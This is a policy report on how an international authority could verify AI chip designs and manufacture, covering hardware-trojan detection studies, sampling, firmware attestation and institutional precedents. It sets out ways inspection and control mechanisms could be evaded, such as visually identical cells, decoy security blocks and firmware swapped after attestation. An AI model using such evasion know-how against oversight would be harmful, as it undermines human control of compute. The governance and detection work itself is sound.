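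Applicants would probably prefer to disclose only the security part of a design. Whether that is enough depends on where the security functions are. If they are in blocks scattered across the chip, as in Petrie's design, reviewers would have to look at the whole layout, since an uncontrolled path could be anywhere. With a FlexHEG, reviewers could closely study the guarantee processor and the enclosure. Once they had confirmed that no data could bypass the processor, they would not need to examine the inside of the AI chip. The applicant could then keep secret most of its arithmetic circuits, which are presumably what competitors most want to see.

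The security part could then be an open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022 as a block to build into larger processors. Publishing such a design need not weaken it. The Skipjack panel concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy, and Petrie's main block holds no secret to steal, only a public key. But Baker and colleagues point out that the open component could be a decoy that the rest of the chip ignores. Reviewers would need to see enough of the surrounding design to rule this out.

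Confidential computing could offer the most privacy. The applicant would load its encrypted files into an isolated environment, which would run the agreed checks and release only the results. This might work well for equivalence checking, where the answer is yes or no. It would be a poor way to look for hidden functions, because an expert who notices something odd needs to investigate further. The reviewers would also have to trust the computer running the checks, which might contain chips from the applicant or one of its rivals. Baker and colleagues warn that such a system is secure only if there are other reasons to trust its hardware and software. The authority would therefore have to examine at least one computer thoroughly by another method before it could use confidential computing.

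None of these methods stops reviewers from learning a chip's weaknesses. The Huawei centre shared its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An international team would include people whose governments would value a list of unfixed flaws in a rival's chips. The authority could give the details to the applicant first and tell member states only whether the design had passed, but the reviewers would still know about the flaws. This is another reason to review a design before manufacture, when the applicant can still keep flaws out of the chips.

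## How would anyone know that the chip made is the chip approved?

The authority would approve a set of design files, but the foundry could make a chip with a different layout by mistake, on its government's orders or in collusion with the applicant. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the design through mask-making and the factory, then take apart some of the finished chips. At best, these checks would prove that the foundry had copied the approved layout, including any hidden circuit that reviewers had missed.

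### From the approved layout to the masks

A matching hash confirms that the foundry received the approved layout. But the foundry's usual edits change the hash, and the new hash doesn't show whether the foundry widened a line or added a wire.

Someone would have to compare the mask data with the approved layout. A program could simulate what the edited shapes in the mask data will print and check that the result matches the layout. Foundries already run such simulations to catch their own errors. An outsider who repeated them would need data about the manufacturing process, which foundries guard as closely as designers guard their layouts. If the files matched, the authority could record a second hash, of the mask data.

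An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. Mask makers routinely scan finished masks for defects, and inspectors could watch or repeat the scan, then number and seal each mask. The foundry would need permission to replace a worn mask or make another set to increase production.

A rogue employee would find it hard to change a mask unnoticed. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many staff would normally know about such a change, because it requires several signatures and leaves a paper trail. This is only one interview, and it describes a company following its normal procedures. If the foundry's managers or its government ordered the change, the signatures would be easy to get, but more people would know about it, and any of them might tell an inspector.

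### Inspectors, cameras and records

An inspector in the factory could not tell by eye whether a wafer carried the approved design. It would be more useful to know which masks went into which machine, and for which wafers. Cameras could film the mask store and the machines, and inspectors could compare the footage with the machines' logs.

Inspectors could also check the number of processors against the number of wafers in the factory's logs. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the H100. If the logs showed 1,000 wafers, there should be about 60,000 processors, each recorded as sold, scrapped or in stock. A surplus would suggest that the factory had printed wafers it didn't log.

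Chip companies collect much of this information for their own purposes. The US Air Force's *MQA Report* describes how companies without factories work with their foundries to gather data at each step of design and production, for quality control and to protect their designs. The US Department of Defense was exploring the same approach for a chip in military GPS receivers. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes digital signatures and hashes that link the design files, the factory's records and the finished chip. But Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* calls implementation of such schemes "spotty, at best".

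Many chips also carry their own electronic identity number. nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* argues that these numbers would be useful for inspection if the foundry committed to its records at the time of manufacture, so that nobody could later change them unnoticed. Inspectors could then trace a chip in a data centre back to its batch.

Someone has to examine the silicon to find out what it contains. A signature shows only that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, so the record could have been false from the start. An altered chip can also have a valid identity number.

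### Taking finished chips apart

In delayering, a laboratory polishes or etches away one layer of the chip at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. Software joins the images, traces the wires and identifies the components. This step, called circuit extraction, produces a netlist that reviewers can compare with the approved one. The industry already uses these methods to investigate faulty chips and gather evidence in intellectual property disputes. But Baker and colleagues consider them technically ambitious for verification between states, and list matching a scanned layout to its hardware description code as an open research problem.

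Delayering destroys the chip. The alternatives that leave it intact are not yet practical, because X-ray imaging at the necessary resolution requires a particle accelerator and infrared images are too coarse.

A cheaper method is to thin the chip from the back until the lowest layer is visible. That layer contains the transistors and the contacts that connect them to the wiring above. One set of images can then show whether the factory used the right components in the right places, but not whether it changed the wiring higher up.

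### What the detection studies found

The best public test of this cheaper method is a 2023 experiment by Endres Puschner and co-authors. It used four real chips, with process sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team created mismatches by altering the chips' digital layouts instead of making sabotaged chips. A second team then tried to find the mismatches by comparing the layouts with images of the chips.

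Some of the changes replaced one standard cell with another. Standard cells are the ready-made patterns from which engineers assemble a chip's logic. There were 24 of these replacements, six for each chip. The second team found 21 and missed three, all in the 28-nanometre chip.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same images again with a better method. They recorded the positions of the small vertical contacts in each cell and averaged up to 50 copies of the cell to remove noise. Their software then checked whether each cell in the chip looked more like the type named in the layout or another type.

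| Process size | Replacements found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replacements found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found all 24, though bright specks in the 65-nanometre images caused thousands of false alarms. Once the images existed, analysing the 28-nanometre chip took about a day on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual review.

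These results are encouraging, but each chip had only six replacements. Three misses out of six are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 per cent. The 2026 method also had the advantage of a published dataset with known answers, while the 2023 team had to search without them.

Dorschel and colleagues also found that, at every process size, some cells with different functions look almost or exactly alike in these images. A well-informed attacker could therefore make changes that the method would miss. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells are so similar.

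Designers can avoid this problem by telling their software not to use the indistinguishable cells. When Dorschel and colleagues did this for a 28-nanometre processor core, its area increased by 0.013 per cent and its power consumption by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. The authority could make the restriction a condition of approval, so that reviewers would refuse a design that inspectors could not check later.

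Neither study tests the manufacturing processes that matter most for AI. Factories have made 28-nanometre chips since about 2011. TSMC makes the H100 with a process from its 5-nanometre family, which has much smaller features and three-dimensional transistors. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart as processes shrink. If the software raised one false alarm for every million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, analysts would have 80,000 false alarms to investigate.

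Newer research has reached 7 nanometres, but only for designs that nobody has manufactured yet. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with a total of 23 designers tried to make layouts resistant to tampering, while three specialists looked for ways to tamper with them. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. This makes checks after manufacture more important but does not show how well they would work.

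No published study is known to have repeated the 2023 comparison on a leading AI chip. Laboratories can take such chips apart, as TechInsights did when it found TSMC's chip inside a Huawei processor. But recognising a whole chip is much easier than finding a few changed cells among billions of transistors.

### How many chips to examine

Since delayering destroys chips, inspectors would examine a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips in a large batch has been altered. The chance that one random chip is sound is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* random chips are all sound is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is therefore:

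P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and inspectors take 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of chips altered | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

For small fractions, the number needed is about 3 divided by *f*. The batch size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

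One per cent of chips without a working meter may be too many to tolerate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One per cent of the lower figure is 15,000 chips, enough for their owner to perform 10²⁵ operations in about eight days at peak speed without any record. If only 1,500 of the 1.5 million lacked a working meter, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

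The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognised only half of them, at random, inspectors would need about 600 samples instead of 300. But if the laboratory's method cannot detect the alteration at all, more samples will not help.

A change in a mask appears every time the factory prints from it. The largest AI processors nearly fill a mask, so each exposure prints a single chip. Every processor printed from an altered mask therefore has the change, and the laboratory needs to examine only one. A mask for a smaller chip might hold four copies, with only one altered. Eleven random samples would then be enough for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip.

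Large samples therefore mainly guard against the factory using a second set of masks for part of its production, or against someone mixing altered chips into an approved batch. It would make sense to examine at least one chip from every known set of masks in great detail, and to give a larger random sample a quicker check.

The factory must not be able to predict which chips inspectors will take. An informal forum post, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, suggests registering the whole batch first and then choosing chips with random numbers that anyone can verify. The organisers could also add chips they had altered themselves, to test the laboratories. The post warns that inspectors may no longer be able to verify the identity of a half-dismantled chip, and that a dishonest laboratory could report a change that was never there. If the authority had laboratories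 in rival states examine separate chips from the same mask set, neither could easily invent a result.

Speed would be a problem too, because a modern chip can have as many as 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that a laboratory can photograph all the layers at once. Inspectors would destroy 30,000 chips to examine 300 examples of each of 100 layers. That is 1.5 to 2 per cent of estimated H100 shipments in 2024. They could spare most of these chips by examining only the security circuits, but then they would know nothing about the rest of the chip.

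### Combining several weak checks

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, covers threats from design through manufacture, including attacks that the imaging studies leave out because they assume an honest designer. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several overlapping ones. It also recommends varying the level of assurance with the importance of the chip, and concentrating on the products and steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would do the verification, using data-sharing methods that protect the companies' secrets.

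Controlling the approved masks doesn't prevent the use of a second set that inspectors have never seen, but sampling the finished chips can reveal those printed from it. Random samples can miss a small number of altered chips, which a careful count of wafers might expose.

The authority could apply its checks in tiers. All registered designs might need a hash and a factory record. Powerful data-centre chips would also need mask control and random delayering, and their security circuits would get the closest inspection. Some preparation would have to start early, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists chip supply-chain tracking among the measures that need substantial work in advance.

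Electrical tests are a cheap addition and might reveal a change in power consumption, but could miss a dormant hidden circuit. Ordinary factory tests miss even accidental faults, and Chen and colleagues report that defective data-centre chips pass them at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. Inspectors would therefore find some chips that differ from the layout for innocent reasons, and would need to check whether other samples had the same difference.

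It may also be possible to use a chip without trusting it. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposed that an untrusted chip should produce a mathematical proof that each result is correct, and that a slower, trusted chip should check the proofs. This would catch a chip that calculated wrongly. But a chip could prove all its results correct and still leak data, or perform calculations that its owner wanted to hide, so the method would not replace inspection under an AI treaty.

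### Firmware after approval

A chip can match its layout exactly and still behave differently later if someone changes its firmware. Delayering cannot detect this in chips already in use, but remote attestation might. As in a location check, an inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs and returns it along with a hash of the firmware it has loaded, which the inspector compares with the hashes of the approved versions.

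The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer, but malicious firmware could still report a false measurement of itself. The first measurement must therefore come from start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to delayer the memory that holds this code in a sample of chips. That should be much easier than examining the whole processor.

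Attestation also describes only one moment. The owner could load approved firmware before an inspection and replace it afterwards. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this. An update could make the chip start only with signed firmware, although some manufacturers have tried this and left weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Inspectors could ask for attestation at unpredictable times and allow little time for an answer, but this may be impossible in a data centre cut off from outside networks. Electricity meters could confirm that the chip had run continuously.

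Another option is a permanent counter in the chip that rises with every clock cycle it runs without properly signed firmware. The counter would have to be large enough not to return to zero during the chip's life. At two billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about two seconds, while a 64-bit one would take almost 300 years. The authority would have to ask for such a counter at the design stage.

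A valid signature does not prove that firmware is safe. An older version may have a flaw that a newer one fixes, but its signature remains valid. The chip would have to block older versions, and the authority would need a way to withdraw approval from any version found to be dangerous. Attestation, like a location check, also fails if someone else has a copy of the chip's key, and the designer may have kept one.

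## Who would run the authority, and who would decide?

The reviewers could work for a treaty agency, national regulators or a neutral laboratory. A treaty agency would have its own inspectors and would approve or refuse designs itself. National regulators would review chips designed in their own countries and recognise one another's approvals. A neutral laboratory would examine designs and report the facts to governments, which would decide what to do.

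| | Treaty agency | Mutual recognition | Neutral laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that join the treaty | Regulators that trust one another | States that accept its methods |
| Source of power | The treaty, which members write into their own laws | National law | Its reputation |
| Voting | Member states vote on a board | Each regulator decides alone | None on individual chips |
| Speed | Slow if the board votes on each design | Fast, unless other countries repeat the review | As fast as the tests, but governments may then delay |
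| Independence | Strong from companies, weak from powerful members | Weak if a country depends on the company under review | Strong if no applicant or state controls its budget |

The laboratory is the least familiar of the three, but arms control has examples. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban sends its members data from sensors around the world, and they decide whether an explosion was a nuclear test. In 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in Salisbury, but its report did not name a culprit. Britain blamed Russia, and Russia denied it. A chip laboratory could likewise establish that a design contained an undeclared command, and governments might still disagree about whether to refuse it.

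### Early design information: the nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. To plan its inspections, it needs to know how each nuclear plant works. Under its 1976 rule, a state normally had to provide design information at least 180 days before nuclear material first entered a plant. By then, the state might have nearly finished building it.

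In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency's board adopted a stricter rule, Modified Code 3.1. A state must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. The state adds detail as the design develops, and inspectors visit during construction to check that the plant matches the documents. Under an equivalent rule for chips, a company would submit the architecture when it decides to develop a chip, then the code and layout, and finally samples from the factory.

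The IAEA has no power to approve or refuse a nuclear plant. It uses the plant's design to decide where to put cameras and seals and what to measure. The precedent therefore supports disclosing chip designs early to an international body, but not giving that body a veto.

Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. The agency replied that Iran could not do this alone. In 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran read the rules as allowing it to wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to enter the plant, so it considered the disclosure on time, but the agency held that Iran should have disclosed the plant when it decided to build it. Iran applied the modified rule again from 2016, under its nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped in 2021.

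The rule's legal status made the dispute harder to settle. Modified Code 3.1 is part of the detailed arrangements under Iran's main safeguards agreement. In 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser told the board that Iran was acting inconsistently with those arrangements, but that it was difficult to say this alone breached the main agreement. A chip treaty could avoid this ambiguity by including the deadline for submitting designs in its own text.

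The disagreement became much worse after Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) withdrew its inspectors for their safety and reported receiving no updated design questionnaires since 13 June. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In February 2026, according to the IAEA (2026), Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" in the circumstances. Four days later the agency asked to examine the design of an Iranian enrichment plant and verify it on site, as it had been due to do in June 2025.

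According to a resolution text circulated by the IAEA (2026), Iran must apply the modified rule and provide preliminary designs. The EU told the board that Iran could not suspend the rule unilaterally. In another statement, the EU said that Iran had given inspectors access to one of its 22 facilities. The agency's legal position may well be right, but it has not led Iran to provide the designs.

### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

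Aviation is the best example of mutual recognition. The country where a company designs an aircraft normally certifies the type, and other countries accept the certificate after more limited checks. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves the design, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. An authority for chips would need to issue much the same three approvals.

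The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aviation but does not certify aircraft. It audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short.

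The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US transport department's inspector general. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, which could push its nose down automatically. During development Boeing increased how far the software could move the tailplane at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff did not know about the change.

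MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Congressional investigators also found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived potential undue pressure. Delegation was one of several causes. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react faster than they did, and many pilots had never heard of MCAS.

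An authority for chips would also have to rely on some of the applicant's tests. The 737 MAX case suggests that it should keep direct control over the review of safety functions and of any change made after the first review. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who observed that a notice saying a lift's owner had inspected it would be less credible than one from an outside inspector.

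The crashes also damaged trust between regulators. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, before the FAA did on 13 March. European regulators then examined Boeing's corrections themselves and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not fly it again until January 2023.

Recognition would be much harder for AI chips. Trager and colleagues argue that the great powers have broadly similar interests in safe aviation but diverging interests in AI. American and European regulators might accept each other's approvals, but it is hard to imagine China accepting an American statement that an Nvidia chip contains no back door, or the United States accepting a Chinese statement about a Huawei chip. Chips are also often designed in one country and made in another. If the United States approved an Nvidia design, Taiwan's government would still have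 to decide whether TSMC could make it.

### What the published plans would set up

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes the most detailed institutions. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy and the budget. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with divisions for chip tracking, technical reviews and several other tasks. The council would appoint the body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them at any time. The council could also invite other states to join its debates and see sensitive information, but those states could not vote.

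Under the draft, monitoring begins at fabrication, so nobody would have to approve the design files. The technical body would still need to know something about the designs to recognise AI chips and to use any monitoring functions built into them, including one that lets the council disable the chips remotely. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or projects. Its staff would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. The staff would not normally look at chip designs, although the organisation might track who owns AI chips. It would also monitor companies directly if their government asked. Direct monitoring might suit a country with one or two chip designers and no reviewers of its own.

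*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, comes closest to controlling chip design. Its members could require the most advanced AI chips to have security features such as location checks, limits on links and a lock that several parties must open before a large training run. Technical experts from the member states would revise the list of features as the technology improved.

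Somebody would have to check that each chip had these features, but Belfield does not propose a body to review designs before manufacture. He also expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears of espionage. Excluding China would make agreement easier, but the agency could not then settle suspicions between the United States and China, which are the main reason to examine designs jointly. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also calls for security hardware in AI chips, but the international agencies it suggests would review the safety of AI systems rather than chip designs.

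### How votes could decide the outcome

Under MIRI's draft, the council needs consensus to act, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If an authority required consensus to approve a chip, China could block every Nvidia design and the United States could block every Huawei one. If it required consensus to refuse a chip, each country could block any refusal of its own companies' chips. The default outcome when members disagree would therefore matter more than the voting rule.

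The draft blocks some activities by default and allows others. Medium-sized training runs cannot start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can withhold it. For chip sales between members, the draft presumes that the sale should be allowed.

Voting rules can determine whether a resolution passes. On 20 November 2025, the IAEA's board passed a resolution urging Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 19 of the 35 members voted for it, three voted against and 12 abstained. The resolution would have failed if it had needed two-thirds of all members (24 votes), or if China, which voted against it, had held a veto.

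Technical staff should decide on individual designs, and member states should vote only on the criteria and the budget. States could keep a limited power to intervene. Under the chemical weapons treaty, for example, a member can demand an inspection of another member, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Similarly, the staff's decision on a chip could stand unless three-quarters of the authority's board rejected it.

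Powerful states might refuse to join on those terms. Trager and colleagues suggest giving them more influence through weighted votes, permanent seats or decisions by consensus, though these would be somewhat less fair. The IAEA reserves ten board seats for the members that its outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A chip authority could reserve seats for countries that lead in chip design or chipmaking equipment.

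Taiwan is the awkward case because it is home to TSMC but isn't a UN member. MIRI's draft points out that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could work for inspecting TSMC, but Taiwan might have all the duties of membership without a vote.

### Finding reviewers

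The authority would need engineers who can read hardware description code, specialists in formal verification, cryptographers, and people who can recognise a suspicious analogue circuit in a layout. It would also need experts in manufacturing, electron microscopy and firmware. None of the plans above estimates how many reviewers the authority would need. The Huawei centre in Britain had 39 staff and dealt with only one company's equipment.

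Most people with recent experience of leading AI chips presumably work for the companies that would be reviewed or their suppliers. Universities and security laboratories have experts in the methods, but few of them will have worked on a chip as large as the H100. Retired engineers may own shares in their former employer. Staff on loan from a company know the latest technology, but they expect to return to that company.

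A strict rule on conflicts of interest could leave almost nobody eligible to review designs. A former Nvidia engineer might favour Nvidia or be hard on AMD. It would be more practical to ban reviewers from holding shares in chip companies, keep them off their former employer's designs for several years, and delay their return to the industry. To manage the remaining conflicts, the authority could form teams whose members have different loyalties and require them to show their evidence.

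The authority would also have to keep the people it trained. The IAEA normally limits professional staff to seven years, which stops them from becoming entrenched but means the agency loses their experience. Under that limit, a reviewer who spent two years learning to assess AI chips would have only five left. Longer contracts for a core of specialists might be a reasonable compromise.

If reviewers from rival states are excluded, their governments will not trust the result, but if they take part, they may learn secrets. Trager and colleagues would leave oversight of the most advanced AI companies to national governments, because states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear know-how. Doing the same for chips would remove the mutual inspection that could reassure a rival.

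Joint teams of American and Chinese reviewers seem necessary to reassure both sides. They could examine the same files under the authority's secrecy rules and sign a common statement of facts, recording any disagreements. Each state might want to reject particular reviewers. The IAEA lets states reject inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this power to exclude several of the agency's most experienced ones. The authority could limit each state to a few rejections per review and replace anyone rejected with someone of similar skill.

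Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could also protect secrets by recommending a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. The United States could, for example, ask the authority to forbid a type of circuit without revealing the attack it allows. They acknowledge that an unexplained recommendation would be less persuasive. China would have good reason to suspect that the real purpose was to obstruct its designers.

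### A place for ethicists and the public

Ethicists could contribute most when the authority chooses its criteria. They could help decide, for instance, how much environmental damage is acceptable, or when a safety function gives a government too much control over a chip's owner. They would contribute much less to checking whether a netlist matches its code.

Company ethics boards show what can go wrong when a board's powers are unclear. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes how Google closed an advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 board members resigned after the company announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An authority would need to specify in advance which decisions require its ethicists' advice and whether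 that advice is binding.

Schuett and colleagues also warn that a part-time board may not be able to review risks properly, and that other teams may become less careful if they rely on it. This would be a serious danger if engineers and an ethics panel each assumed the other had decided whether a chip was acceptable.

Members of the public could not see confidential designs, but they could comment on draft criteria and read summaries of decisions. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsibly sourced wood, also has a general assembly in which environmental, social and economic chambers have equal voting power. The authority could create a similar assembly to vote on environmental and labour standards, with seats for people who live near mines and chip factories. It would be harder for the assembly to vote on security standards, because it could not see much of the evidence.

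### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

The time limit for a review could start on the day the applicant submits a complete set of files, and pause only while the applicant answers a written question. Applicants would then gain nothing by submitting confusing files.

But deadlines can make reviewers careless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on standard new drugs within ten months of accepting an application and on priority drugs within six. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the risk is plausible. The authority could set intermediate deadlines for the architecture, code and layout, and allow one extension if reviewers explained in writing what they still had to check.

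The authority would need to act faster if a dangerous flaw were discovered after a chip was approved. MIRI's draft lets the director-general change some technical limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. An authority could suspend a chip's approval on the same terms, so that production would stop while reviewers investigated but one official could not keep it stopped indefinitely.

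When the authority refuses a design, it should name the criterion the design failed, describe the evidence, and explain what change would be enough. The applicant would need the full details, while other companies could learn from a summary that omits the secrets. The authority should also give reasons when it approves a design, because a rival state might want to challenge the approval.

If an applicant appeals on technical grounds, new reviewers could repeat the check. If the applicant claims that the authority misread its own rules, a small tribunal of lawyers and engineers could decide the appeal. Member states should also be able to appeal against the approval of another country's chip, because applicants would have no reason to challenge wrongful approvals of their own designs.

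The tribunal would have to withstand political pressure. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges and the existing judges' terms ran out. The authority could avoid this by keeping each judge in office until a successor arrived, or by filling vacancies at random from a list members had already approved.

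### Money and capture

Under MIRI's draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, pay for the regular budget. They are the states most able to pay, but either could weaken the technical body by withholding its share. Spreading the cost among more states would reduce this risk, as would a reserve large enough to cover a year or two of work.

Applicants could pay instead, as drug companies do for much of the FDA's work on new medicines. Reviewers might then come to see applicants as customers, particularly if companies can choose who reviews them, as they can with the laboratories that test smartcard chips. To reduce that risk, the authority could charge a fixed fee whatever the result, put the money in a common fund and assign the reviewers itself.

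The Huawei centre is an extreme case, because Huawei owned it, funded it and employed its staff. Yet its criticism of the company was public, British security officials led its oversight board, and outside auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. A review funded by the company can therefore still have value, but it needs strong outside supervision.

Governments can capture an authority as easily as companies can. Trager and colleagues recommend a permanent staff independent of the member states, and regional quotas to stop a few countries from filling most of the posts. They also describe industries in which an accreditation body audits the organisations that issue certificates. Planted faults could test the design reviewers as well as the laboratories that take chips apart. An outside group would submit designs containing faults and publish how many the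 reviewers found. The OPCW already runs similar tests on its chemical laboratories, which have to identify the substances in test samples to keep their status.

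## How could approval be enforced against companies and states that refuse?

The authority could stop a chip only if foundries obeyed its decisions. Governments could enforce those decisions by forbidding foundries to make masks for unapproved designs. The leading foundries make most of their advanced masks themselves, so the ban would apply to very few companies. It would be much weaker against a state with its own designers and foundries.

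### A handful of suppliers

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory. TSMC dominates both the manufacture of processors and the packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to its packaging at a comparable scale.

In the table, the general foundry shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce, and the memory shares are from Counterpoint Research. The figure for advanced processors is from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty.

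| Product | Main suppliers | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of all kinds made under contract | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 70, 7 and 5 per cent of revenue | Second quarter of 2025 |
| The most advanced processors for AI chips | TSMC | About 90 per cent | 2025 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100 per cent | 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62, 21 and 17 per cent of shipments | Second quarter of 2025 |

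The authority would have no police, so the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States would have to ban refused chips in their own laws. If one of them ignored a refusal, the others could still act. For example, if Taiwan let TSMC make a refused chip, South Korea could tell SK Hynix and Samsung not to supply memory for it, which would leave the processor nearly useless for large models. The Dutch government could stop ASML from sending TSMC spare parts, but that would also delay production of phones and laptops worldwide, so it would be more useful as a threat.

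This concentration may not last. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, it erodes by about 2032 because restricted countries build their own factories and developers learn to train large models on scattered chips. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036. Security functions inside the chip would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If chip companies began in January 2027, the functions would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. That would probably be too late in the pessimistic scenario, but one to three and a half years before the concentration erodes in the optimistic one.

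The dates are scenarios and could easily be wrong by several years. The authority would also need none of these functions just to refuse a chip. It could refuse one for exceeding a speed limit or containing an undeclared command as soon as governments had passed the laws and reviewers were ready.

### Article VI of the draft treaty

The fullest published plan for controlling chip production is Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty. Under its terms:

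- Inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre.
- A factory that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body accepts its arrangements.
- Members may not sell AI chips or the equipment for making them without permission, and the technical body presumes that any sale to a non-member should be refused.
- Members also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, or the equipment for making those.
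- Equipment sales between members need the consensus of the Executive Council, which considers whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty.
- The council may limit yearly production to what members need to replace old chips and expand modestly, so that nobody can build up a stockpile and then withdraw.

The second rule could also cover design approval. A factory would then have to stop if inspectors could not track its chips or if it was making chips from an unapproved design.

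The proposal's main precedent is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories, weigh the vehicles that left and X-ray some of them. This worked because a missile is large and has a recognisable shape. Inspectors would learn very little from a truck full of chips, so they would need access to the factory itself.

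### A state with its own chip industry

China could refuse to take part and keep making AI chips. Its largest foundry, SMIC, has made 7-nanometre chips for several years without EUV machines, which the Netherlands does not let ASML sell to China. SMIC instead uses older lithography machines and exposes each layer several times, which adds steps and makes more of the chips faulty.

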